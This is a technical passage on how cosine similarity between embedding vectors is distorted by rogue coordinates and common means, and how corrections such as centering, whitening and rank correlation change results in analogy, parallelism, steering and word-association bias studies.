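Whitening therefore replaces the ordinary dot product with one weighted by the inverse covariance. A direction with variance 400 gets a weight of 1/400, and one with variance 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The causal inner product, used in work on concept directions, also weights by an inverse covariance. The whitening matrix W does not appear in the formula, so PCA and ZCA whitening give identical cosines.

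ZCA whitening turns the two items of the small cloud into (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the offsets into (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Before whitening, the offsets had a cosine of 0.8 over their first two coordinates. Those coordinates are positively correlated across the cloud, so whitening removes this similarity, and the offsets now agree only in the third, rogue coordinate.

The choice of whitening matrix matters to anyone who inspects individual coordinates afterwards. Kessy and colleagues proved that ZCA keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals, so each new coordinate roughly corresponds to an old one. PCA sorts the coordinates by their original variance, which makes it easy to keep only the first few. Kessy and colleagues also note that whitening does not strictly require centering, because the covariance is the same either way. But cosines between items do require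 it, because without centering the whitened items have a cosine of 0.94 instead of −0.33.

Whitening controls only the mean and the covariance, so embeddings with equal variance in every direction can still contain a great deal of structure. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) searched for the rotation of whitened word embeddings that made the coordinates as independent as possible. Many of the resulting axes had a recognizable topic, such as cars or dishes, and embeddings trained separately on seven languages had largely the same axes.

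### Rank correlation

The corrections so far require estimating a mean or covariance from a sample. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, proposed a correction that needs only the two vectors being compared. They treated each word vector's coordinates as a list of observations. If both lists average to zero, cosine similarity equals the Pearson correlation. The averages were close to zero in the static embeddings they examined. Because a single outlying coordinate can distort a Pearson correlation, they used a rank correlation instead.

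To compute Spearman's version, replace each value by its rank within its own vector, then correlate the ranks. If no values are tied, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks of coordinate i in the two vectors,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

A value's rank cannot exceed d, however extreme the value is, so one coordinate can contribute at most 3(d − 1)/(d(d + 1)) to the rank correlation. This limit is 0.004 in 768 dimensions. In three dimensions it is 0.5, and the rogue coordinate accounts for all of the 0.500 correlation between the offsets.

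Zhelezniak and colleagues first tested whether the values in each vector followed a normal distribution. On SimLex-999, 96% of GloVe vectors failed the test but only 6% of word2vec vectors did. As they expected, rank correlation raised GloVe's agreement with human ratings from 40.8 to 46.0 and made little difference to word2vec's, which went from 44.2 to 43.9.

Rank correlation does not remove a common mean unless the mean is the same in all coordinates. Suppose half the coordinates have mean 3 and half have mean −3, all with variance 1. In nearly every vector, the coordinates in the first half then rank above those in the second, and two unrelated vectors have a rank correlation of about 0.75. The items above have a rank correlation of 1.000 for the same reason, since the coordinates of all eight vectors are in the same order. Rank correlation also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating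 the first two axes by 45 degrees changes the value for the offsets from 0.5 to 1.

### How whitening reached sentence embeddings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, set out to explain why sentence vectors averaged from BERT agreed with human similarity ratings less well than averaged GloVe vectors on a standard benchmark. They argued that BERT's vectors contained the relevant information but that cosine similarity did not capture it. Their method, BERT-flow, trains an invertible neural network to map the sentence vectors onto a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions. It raised the rank correlation with human ratings by 8 points on average.

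Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, replaced the network with PCA whitening and got similar or better results on most benchmarks. They estimated the covariance either from sentences in natural language inference (NLI) datasets or from the benchmark's own sentences, including the test sentences but not their ratings. Their results for BERT-base on two benchmarks show how much this choice matters:

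| Correction | Reference sentences | STS-B | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT-flow | NLI | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| BERT-flow | Benchmark | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| Whitening | NLI | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| Whitening, top 256 directions | NLI | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| Whitening | Benchmark | 71.3 | 60.6 |
| Whitening, top 256 directions | Benchmark | 71.4 | 62.2 |

A week later, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) published the same idea in *WhiteningBERT*. Whitening raised the average score over seven benchmarks by 4 to 8 points for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. LaBSE, which its developers had already trained to place translations close together, gained only 0.15 points. Huang and colleagues called the improvement consistent, but scores on one of the benchmarks, SICK-R, fell by 1 to 6 points in all four models.

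Su and colleagues justified whitening by arguing that the cosine formula is valid only in an orthonormal basis, which BERT's vectors might not have. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* repeats this argument for a 2026 method that whitens embeddings to choose training examples for language models. The argument is only a heuristic. Whitening replaces one dot product with another, and the SICK-R scores show that the new one does not always match human judgments better.

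### Choices that alter the result

The reference sample determines which component is treated as common to all the vectors. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, pointed out that a plain average over a vocabulary gives every word equal weight, so rare words dominate it. They weighted each word by its frequency in text instead. On STS-B, plain centering lowered GloVe's score from 46.2 to 45.2, while weighted centering raised it to 52.3. Plain whitening reached 52.2 and weighted whitening 66.9. Hidden states collected from running text don't need these weights, because frequent words already appear more often. Unembedding vectors come one per vocabulary entry, so researchers have to choose whether to weight them by frequency.

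A few unusual tokens can also dominate the estimates. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, one coordinate averages 2,557 at the first token and has ordinary values elsewhere. In texts of 128 tokens, its standard deviation is about 225, almost entirely because of first tokens. After standardization, first tokens are still about 11 standard deviations from the mean, and the coordinate barely varies among ordinary tokens. Excluding first tokens before computing the mean and standard deviation avoids both problems.

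Whitening needs far more vectors than standardization does. With 3,072 vectors in 768 dimensions, the standard error of a single coordinate's variance is about 2.6% if its values are normally distributed. The variances along the principal components, which whitening equalizes, are much harder to estimate. According to random matrix theory, if n vectors come from a cloud with variance 1 in all d directions, these measured variances fall between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², here 0.25 and 2.25. Whitening would therefore give some directions nine times the weight of others because of sampling error alone. With 100 vectors per dimension, the ratio falls to 1.5.

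If there are no more vectors than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual solution, ridge regularization, is to add a small constant ε to every eigenvalue. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used it to compare two directions in Qwen2.5 models, one separating correct from incorrect reasoning and the other separating refusals from compliance with harmful requests. They estimated each layer's covariance from 600 hidden states in 2,048 or 3,584 dimensions and set ε to 0.001.

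A sample of 600 centered vectors varies in at most 599 directions. At least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger therefore had a measured variance of zero, and each received a weight of 1,000, versus about 1 for a direction with variance 1. Zhu and colleagues found consistently negative whitened cosines in the middle and late layers, and concluded that improving reasoning pushes the model away from refusal. They checked that the calculation was numerically stable, but this does not establish that the weights are meaningful. Repeating the comparison with much larger values of ε would show how much the result depends on directions in which the sample did not vary.

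Whitening amplifies noise even with unlimited data. Suppose that 100 of 768 directions carry information and have variance 1, while the other 668 contain only noise with variance 0.001. Two near-copies of a sentence have the same values in the informative directions and independent noise in the rest, so their cosine is about 0.993. Whitening scales the noise up to variance 1, and the cosine falls to 100/768, or about 0.13.

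A ridge constant ε limits this damage, because a direction with variance λ ends up with variance λ/(λ + ε). *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) likens its effect to a low-pass filter, which suppresses fine detail. In the example, ε = 0.001 raises the cosine only to 0.23, while ε = 0.1 raises it to 0.93. The right ε depends on the variances, so a constant that suits one model may be far too small for another. A larger ε also lets the high-variance directions dominate again. In the small cloud, ε = 1 raises the cosine between the offsets from 0.50 to 0.71, and a very large ε returns it to 0.998.

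Keeping only the strongest directions is another way to limit noise. Su and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they discarded the weakest 512 of BERT's 768 directions, they recovered 1.3 to 1.6 points on SICK-R, and STS-B changed by less than a point.

All-but-the-top deletes directions from the top of the spectrum, and deleting one more can reverse the result. In the small cloud, deleting two directions instead of one changes the cosine between the offsets from 0.8 to −1 and reduces both items to zero vectors, which have no cosine. The d/100 rule comes from 300-dimensional static embeddings. It would delete 41 directions from a model with 4,096 dimensions, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting seven was too many in RoBERTa's last layer. It is safer to report results for a range of deletion counts.

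Researchers who study several layers must also decide whether to pool them when estimating the mean and covariance. Hämmerl and colleagues, who measured the two layers on different texts, report that coordinate 588 of XLM-R averages −15.2 in layer 8 and 17.9 in the output layer. A pooled mean would be close to zero and would leave a large common component in both layers. Separate estimates remove this component, but they also give each layer its own scale, so a higher whitened cosine in one layer may reflect a change in the covariance.

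### Choosing a correction

The choice of correction should depend on the mean cosine, each coordinate's share and variance, and the spectrum. These need checking again afterward, because centering brings the mean cosine close to zero even when one coordinate still determines every comparison.

| Diagnosed problem | Correction | What it assumes to be irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| High mean cosine, but no coordinate or direction with outsized variance | Centering | Whatever all the items share |
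| Extreme values at a few tokens, such as the first | Leaving out those tokens | The tokens themselves |
| One rogue coordinate known to hold nothing of interest | Zeroing it, then centering | Everything in that coordinate |
| Coordinates with very different means and variances | Standardization | The mean and scale of each coordinate |
| A dominant direction spread over many coordinates | All-but-the-top | Everything in the deleted directions |
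| Unequal variance and correlations across many directions, with far more vectors than dimensions | Whitening, with a ridge constant or only the strongest directions | All differences in variance, and all correlations |
| A few extreme coordinates and no reference sample | Rank correlation | The size of each value, apart from its rank |

Centering with a single mean is never enough to correct offsets. If a rogue coordinate or a dominant direction makes unrelated offsets look parallel, the correction has to remove or rescale that coordinate or direction.

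## Offsets and parallelism

Subtracting one word vector from another to get an offset cancels their common mean, but the analogy test brings the mean back by adding the offset to another word vector. Tests that compare offsets with each other avoid this problem, though a single dominant coordinate can still determine their results.

### The analogy test

Take "France is to Paris as China is to Beijing" and call the four words a, a\*, b and b\*. The test adds the offset $o_a = a^* - a$ to b, then looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum. It succeeds if that word is b\*. Fournier and colleagues split the dot product behind this cosine into three terms, with $o_b = b^* - b$:

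$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b$$

Only $o_a \cdot o_b$ compares the two offsets. The term $b \cdot b^*$ reflects how similar China is to Beijing, and $o_a \cdot b$ does not depend on the answer. Fournier and colleagues computed the terms for word2vec on BATS, a set of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The similarity between the starting word and the answer was large, and the offset term was almost always smaller.

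Researchers bar the three input words from being the answer because, as Linzen observed in 2016, the test otherwise usually returns one of them, most often b. When Fournier and colleagues lifted the ban, word2vec's accuracy on inflections such as plurals fell from 68.6% to 9.9%, but its accuracy on encyclopedic relations such as animals and their sounds stayed at about 20%. One possible reason is that two animals can make the same sound, in which case the ban rules out the correct answer.

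The sum $b + o_a$ is often closer to the starting word $b$ than to the target $b^*$ because the offsets $o_a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$ are not parallel enough. If all word vectors have length 1, the sum is closer to $b^*$ only if $(b + o_a)\cdot(b^* - b)$ is positive. This expression equals $o_a \cdot o_b - \lVert o_b\rVert^2/2$, so two offsets of equal length need a cosine above 0.5. In word2vec, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the type of relation.

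When vectors differ in length, a common mean can also make cosine rank the starting word above the correct answer. Suppose that, relative to the mean, China is at (0, 4), Beijing is at (8, 7) and the offset from France to Paris is (4, 0). China plus the offset is (4, 4), which has a cosine of 0.998 with Beijing and 0.707 with China. Adding a common mean of 100 as a third coordinate leaves the offset unchanged, but the cosines become 0.9988 with Beijing and 0.9992 with China. The ranking changes because a large common mean makes cosine rank words by distance, and the sum is closer to China (4) than to Beijing (5).

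Excluding China from the answers hides this failure without correcting it. The test then returns the nearest remaining word, which may be Beijing only because Beijing is close to China.

### True pairs and shuffled pairs

Fournier and colleagues defined two scores to measure the offsets themselves. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between all offsets of one relation. The pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between offsets of the true pairs exceeds one between offsets of shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. Its chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

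The earlier formula for mean cosine shows what shuffling does. Let δ be the average offset and T the total variance of the offsets. Then

$$\text{offset concentration} \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + T}$$

The average offset is the mean of the end words minus the mean of the start words, so shuffling the partners does not change it. But if true partners vary together, their offsets vary less than shuffled ones, so T is smaller and the score is higher. The shuffled score therefore measures only the gap between the two classes of words.

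The results for word2vec, averaged over the relations of each type, were:

| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Synonyms, antonyms and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Offset concentration, random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |

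By the formula, correct pairing removes about 70% of the offsets' variance for inflections but only about 17% for encyclopedic relations. These figures are rough because each score averages several relations. For encyclopedic relations, offsets that start from random words are even slightly more parallel than the real ones, because a cluster of end words is enough to make offsets parallel.

The new scores also changed the ranking of embeddings. On inflections, word2vec beat Numberbatch, an embedding trained partly on a knowledge base, by 68.6% to 36.0% in the analogy test, but Numberbatch led by 0.924 to 0.851 in pairing consistency. GPT-2's input embeddings scored 0.513 on encyclopedic relations, close to chance.

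A pairing consistency score can be low even when the relation is real. If a dominant direction varies independently of the relation, it widens the distributions of both true and shuffled cosines, so they overlap more and the score moves toward 0.5.

### The parallelism score

Neuroscientists use a similar measure, the parallelism score, for the activity of groups of neurons. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, took the score from a 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex by Bernardi and colleagues and applied it to Llama and Qwen models. The models answered "left" or "right" to made-up words and received a reward for correct answers. From time to time, the hidden rule changed without notice, flipping all the correct answers. The rule in force, the response and the size of the reward define eight conditions,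 four under each rule.

The score for the rule is computed in four steps:

1. Average the hidden states within each condition.
2. Match each condition under one rule with a condition under the other, and subtract to get four offsets.
3. Average the cosines of the six pairs of offsets.
4. Repeat this for all 24 possible matchings and keep the highest average.

The four offsets have the same sum in every matching, so the highest average tends to come from the matching with the shortest offsets, which pairs conditions that are close together. Taking the maximum over matchings also biases the score upward, so any baseline has to include the same search, as Zeng and Wang's does.

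### How parallel random offsets are

To judge whether a cosine between offsets is high, one needs to know what unrelated offsets would give. Let u and v be independent random offsets with mean zero and the same covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are λ₁ to λ_d. The average of u·v is zero because the means are zero. The average of its square is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the average squared length of each offset is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the lengths vary little, then

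$$\text{variance of } \cos(u,v) \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{PR}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of the offsets. The typical deviation from zero is therefore 1/√PR. With 768 directions of equal variance, it is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.2 would be far outside chance. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest, the participation ratio is 1.23 and the typical deviation is 0.90.

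The second figure applies when offsets have constant length, for example when the dominant coordinate takes one of two opposite values. If the coordinate instead follows a normal distribution, some offsets have small values in it, and the deviation is about 0.67. In both cases, a single high cosine is not evidence of a shared relation.

Averaging over many offsets helps because positive and negative cosines cancel. The table gives the typical deviation of the average cosine over all pairs in a set of unrelated offsets.

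| Variance of the offsets | One pair | 4 offsets (6 pairs) | 50 offsets (1,225 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in 768 directions | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 90% in one direction | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.026 |

A dominant direction that varies at random thus adds noise without raising the expected score. The noise is small enough to ignore for most purposes with 50 word pairs, but not with the four offsets used in the parallelism score. If the dominant coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, it has the same sign in all four offsets one time in eight, and their average cosine is then about 0.9. The search over matchings makes high values even more likely.

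### When a dominant coordinate inflates parallelism

A dominant coordinate raises the expected score if the two sides of the contrast differ systematically on it. Suppose the offsets of a relation share a component of squared length 1 and have a total variance of 9. Their mean cosine is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. If the same side of every pair is also higher by 9 on a rogue coordinate, the squared length of the average offset rises to 1 + 81 = 82, and the mean cosine rises to about 82/(82 + 9) = 0.90.

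Shuffling the pairs would reveal this. If the shuffled offsets have twice the variance, their mean cosine is 0.82, so most of the 0.90 does not depend on the pairing.

The properties that earlier sections linked to extreme values (frequency, position and punctuation) often differ between the two sides of a contrast. Derived words such as "happiness" tend to be rarer than the words they come from, and questions and statements end in different punctuation marks. Position can differ even between singulars and plurals, which matters in GPT-2 because the first position has extreme values. A singular noun on its own may be one token at position 0, while the last token of its plural is at position 1 if the tokenizer splits the word. The offsets from such singulars to their plurals then all contain the same large difference caused by position.

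Offsets between models are an extreme example. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) rotated one model's vectors to match another's and subtracted the two vectors for the same input. Across inputs, these offsets had mean cosines of 0.87 to 0.96, and the values were also high for networks with random weights. The two models have different means, so every offset contains the same difference between them. Shang and colleagues therefore included the measure as a control.

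### One coordinate in the direction for "not"

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found both inflation and deflation in current models. They tested whether models represent negation the same way across languages, using sentence pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight".

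Six open models received the sentences with an instruction to translate them. Each pair's difference is the negative sentence's hidden state minus the positive one's, at one layer and one token. The negation direction for a language is the average of these differences over 150 pairs. The four languages give six cosines between directions. The table shows the mean of these cosines before and after setting the largest coordinate to zero, along with that coordinate's share of each direction's squared length.

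| Model | Share of squared length | Mean cosine | Mean cosine without the coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

The 0.960 of Gemma-3-4B follows from two parts. Suppose the coordinate has the same sign in two directions and holds shares ρ₁ and ρ₂ of their squared lengths. If the remaining coordinates have a cosine of c, the full cosine is

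$$\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2} + \sqrt{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_2)}\;c$$

With both shares at 0.89, the middle of the range, and c = 0.643, the cosine is 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.643 = 0.96. The single coordinate contributes 0.89 and the other coordinates contribute 0.07. Even if the remaining parts pointed in exactly opposite directions, the cosine would still be 0.78.

The same formula explains why the cosine rises in Gemma-3-1B. For the languages with the largest and smallest shares, 0.527 and 0.002, it gives a cosine of 0.03 + 0.69 × 0.642 = 0.47. The coordinate lengthens one direction but barely lengthens the other, which lowers their cosine. If only one of the four languages had the large share, the mean over all six pairs would be about 0.56, close to the reported 0.540.

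Without the correction, the larger Gemma models would seem to share negation across languages far more than Qwen and Llama do. Sharing would also seem to increase with size within Gemma, from 0.54 to 0.96. After the correction, all six models score between 0.64 and 0.68, and both patterns almost disappear.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the output. During translation, they shifted the source sentence's hidden states by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction. They then counted how often the translation gained or lost a negation but otherwise kept its content. Across models and languages, the English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%. Random directions of the same length typically added it in no cases and removed it in at most 8%.

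Zeroing the coordinate in the three Gemma models changed these success rates by less than one percentage point on average and by four at most, so the coordinate that almost entirely determined the cosine was unnecessary for controlling negation. However, the researchers also restored each direction to its original length after the deletion, which made the remaining coordinates about three times as large in Gemma-3-4B. Adding only the deleted coordinate would show more directly whether it has any effect of its own.

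The corrected cosines may still include a shared effect of position, since negated sentences usually have an extra word. Comparing sentences with and without an added word such as "soon" could measure that effect. For now, the successful steering across languages is stronger evidence for a shared representation of negation than a cosine of 0.65.

### Averaging raises the cosine

A cosine of 0.65 between negation directions is not comparable to one of 0.30 between word2vec offsets, because each negation direction is an average of 150 offsets. Averaging N offsets divides their variance by N, so two independently averaged directions for the same contrast have a cosine of about

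$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + T/N}$$

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide data to check this formula. They had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness, and computed a direction for each pair by subtracting one side's mean hidden state from the other's. With 8 stories on each side, two independently extracted directions for the same pair had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. That implies a variance T of roughly 9 to 12.5 times ‖δ‖². The formula predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, which matches the measured values. With 500 stories, it predicts about 0.98, somewhat below the measured 0.994 to 0.995.

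The same formula gives a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.10 between offsets from single pairs of stories. The same data can therefore show weak parallelism between single offsets and nearly perfect parallelism between averaged directions. High agreement between averages shows that a direction is reproducible, but not that it reflects meaning, because an effect of sentence length would be just as reproducible.

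Comparing each offset with the average of its own set raises the cosine in another way, because the average contains that offset. If N offsets have a mean pairwise cosine of s, Fournier and colleagues showed that their mean cosine with the average direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,s}$$

For 50 unrelated offsets, this is 0.14 rather than 0, and for s = 0.1 it is 0.34.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used this kind of comparison on 36 sets of questions about a model's behavior and personality. The more closely the offsets agreed with their average, the more reliably the average steered Llama 2-7B-Chat. Agreement can be compared fairly only between sets of similar size, because the chance level depends on N. Braun also found that different styles of prompt gave different directions that steered about equally well, so a low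 cosine between two directions does not show that they have different effects.

### Additive structure in image embeddings

Parallel offsets are also central to the idea that models build representations from separate parts. If an image's vector is the sum of one vector for its shape and one for its color, then changing red to blue adds the same offset whatever the shape. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proved that generalizing to new combinations, under an idealized definition, requires this additive structure and requires the offsets of different concepts to be at right angles.

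To test for additivity, they averaged the vectors of all images that share a value, such as "red", and used these averages to reconstruct each image's vector. The score is the share of variance that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum\lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert z - \bar z\rVert^2}$$

Here z is an image's vector, ẑ is its reconstruction and z̄ is the mean of all the vectors. A direction with high variance dominates both sums, so the score can be high even if the reconstruction fails in every other direction.

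Uselis and colleagues illustrated the problem with artificial two-dimensional data. In one example, noise disturbed the additive structure, and whitening lowered the score from 0.813 to 0.509. In another, the vectors contained no information about one of the two concepts, yet the score was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

After whitening, both directions have the same variance, so the score is the average of the scores in the two directions. If one direction encodes a concept perfectly and the other contains only noise, the score is about 0.5. The whitened score of 0.564 therefore does not imply that the vectors encode both concepts moderately well.

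For image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, the whitened scores were about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. Models with higher scores were better at recognizing concepts in combinations absent from their classifiers' training data.

Uselis and colleagues measured orthogonality between concepts using the original, unwhitened vectors. The mean absolute cosine between directions of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in a randomly initialized one. They took the difference as a sign that training makes concepts more orthogonal. However, the absolute cosine of random directions averages about 0.8/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio. Unrelated directions would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 if the participation ratio were 44 to 79, and 0.32 if it were about 6. Training may therefore only have spread the variance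 over more directions. Reporting the participation ratios would help separate the two explanations.

### Controls in recent studies

Recent studies used quite different controls, and each leaves some confound open.

| Study | Controls | What could still raise the parallelism or similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Zeroing the largest coordinate, steering with random directions | The extra word in negated sentences |
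| Zeng and Wang | Shuffling coordinates, permuting labels across sessions | Rogue dimensions, differences between models |
| Shang and colleagues | Whitening, fitting the rotation on separate inputs, untrained networks | Features such as text length that all trained models encode |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Matched stories, independently extracted directions, new languages and genres | Any other difference that recurs between the matched stories |

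Zeng and Wang's shuffled baseline can be too easy to beat, though it looks reasonable. They shuffled the order of the coordinates separately for each condition and recomputed the parallelism score. Suppose one rogue coordinate shifts by the same large amount whenever the rule changes. Before shuffling, all four offsets point along that coordinate and the score is close to 1. Shuffling moves the coordinate's value to a different position in each condition, so the baseline score is close to 0. The original score therefore beats the baseline even though a single coordinate produces it.

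Their main comparison is less exposed to this problem. In some sessions, the model made one mistake after the rule flipped and then answered correctly for words it had not yet seen under the new rule. Just before a new word appeared, the parallelism score for the rule was about 0.70 in these sessions and 0.60 in the others. Zeng and Wang tested this difference by permuting the labels of whole sessions, which leaves each session's geometry intact. But larger models had more of the successful sessions, so differences in geometry between large and small models could contribute to the result. Permuting labels only among sessions of the same model would remove this possibility.

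Comparing the same models before and after training on the task avoids this problem. Their average score rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and the share of successful sessions rose from 16.2% to 76.1%.

### Classifiers tested on held-out conditions

Another way to test for a shared direction is to train a classifier on some conditions and test it on others. Zeng and Wang trained linear classifiers to tell the two rules apart using three of the four conditions for each rule, then tested them on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over all 16 choices of held-out conditions. Neuroscientists call this measure cross-condition generalization performance.

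A linear classifier can give a noisy coordinate little weight, but the cosine between two offsets counts it in full. Suppose the class means differ by 1 on one coordinate in both conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. On a rogue coordinate, the standard deviation within each class is 20, and the means happen to differ by 2 in the training condition and by −2 in the held-out one. The offsets are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their cosine is −0.6. The best linear classifier for the training condition divides each difference by the coordinate's variance, so its weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 2/400 = 0.005. If the values are normally distributed, it classifies about 84% of examples correctly in both conditions.

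This protection depends on regularization, the penalty that training places on large weights. A coordinate with small values needs a large weight to influence the result, so the penalty favors coordinates with large values. For a linear discriminant, a standard type of classifier, the regularized weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \varepsilon I)^{-1}\delta$$

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, δ is the difference between their means and ε is the strength of the penalty. With ε = 0, the classifier fully corrects for unequal variance, as whitening does. As ε grows, the weights become proportional to δ, the raw offset. In the example they approach 1 and 2, and the accuracy falls to about 52% in the training condition and just under 50% in the held-out one. A strongly regularized classifier is thus exposed to the same rogue coordinate as the parallelism score.

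Standardizing the coordinates first would restore the 84% in this example, whatever the penalty. Zeng and Wang standardized them for their classifiers, using only the training data, but do not describe doing so for the parallelism score. This difference alone could make the two measures disagree.

Leaving out the penalty does not fully solve the problem either. By default, Zeng and Wang sampled 15 trials per condition, which gives 90 training examples. With more than 89 dimensions, many classifiers can usually separate 90 examples perfectly. Their support vector machine selects the one with the widest margin between the classes, and that choice again depends on the scale of each coordinate.

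A classifier can also succeed with too little data to determine its direction well. Scherbakov and colleagues' directions, estimated from only 8 stories on each side, ranked a held-out story correctly against one of the opposite kind in 81% to 93% of comparisons. Yet two such directions had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. Noise in a direction does little harm to classification if the stories vary little along the noisy part.

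Held-out conditions protect against differences that vary between conditions, but not against those shared by all of them. If negated sentences are longer in every language, a classifier could learn length from English and still succeed in French. Ruling that out would require held-out sentences in which the negated ones aren't longer, for example a set where the positive sentences are longer instead.

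## Similarity between words and sentences, and tests of association

The best-known test for social bias in word vectors uses cosine similarity, but it in effect measures words along a single offset. A dominant coordinate, or a correction that changes the offset, can therefore hide, create or reverse an apparent bias.

### How the association test works

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from their reaction times. One version measures whether a model associates musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. It needs two sets of target words, X (instruments) and Y (weapons), and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and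 B (unpleasant). The association of a target word w is its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two sets of target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ over } X - \text{mean of } s \text{ over } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all target words}}$$

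The effect size runs from −2 to 2, and a positive value means that instruments are closer to the pleasant words than weapons are. To test significance, researchers repeatedly divide the target words into two sets at random. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the original division.

If ŵ is the vector of w scaled to length 1, and g is the average scaled vector of A minus that of B, the association is simply

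$$s(w) = \hat w \cdot g$$

The test ranks target words by their position along g, the offset from "unpleasant" to "pleasant". If a common mean shrinks every association by the same factor, d and the p-value stay the same because both depend only on relative differences, so this shrinkage alone cannot make the test miss a bias.

A rogue coordinate can reverse the result of an association test. Suppose one coordinate encodes pleasantness and has a standard deviation of 1, while a rogue coordinate has a standard deviation of 20. Pleasant words are higher than unpleasant ones by 1 on the first coordinate and lower by 0.5 on the second. Instruments are higher than weapons by 2 on the first and by 10 on the second. If the vectors have similar lengths, the difference in association is proportional to 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so weapons seem more pleasant than instruments. Dividing each coordinate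 by its standard deviation changes the result to 1 × 2 − 0.025 × 0.5, or about 1.99, so instruments seem more pleasant.

The permutation test does not detect this error. It shuffles only the target words, so a significant result shows that instruments and weapons differ along g, not that g represents pleasantness. Shuffling the attribute words as well would show how often an arbitrary direction produces an effect of the same size.

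The effect size also does not show which of the two target sets is responsible for it. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) therefore added measurements for each target set separately and for each pairing of a target set with an attribute set. A common mean in the embeddings can affect the pairing measurements more, because they do not subtract similarity to one attribute set from similarity to the other.

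### What whitening changed

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after ZCA whitening. The tests cover flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, European-American and African-American names (three tests), gender (three tests), mental and physical illness, and young and old people's names. The models were GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two SimCSE models, which are contrastively trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

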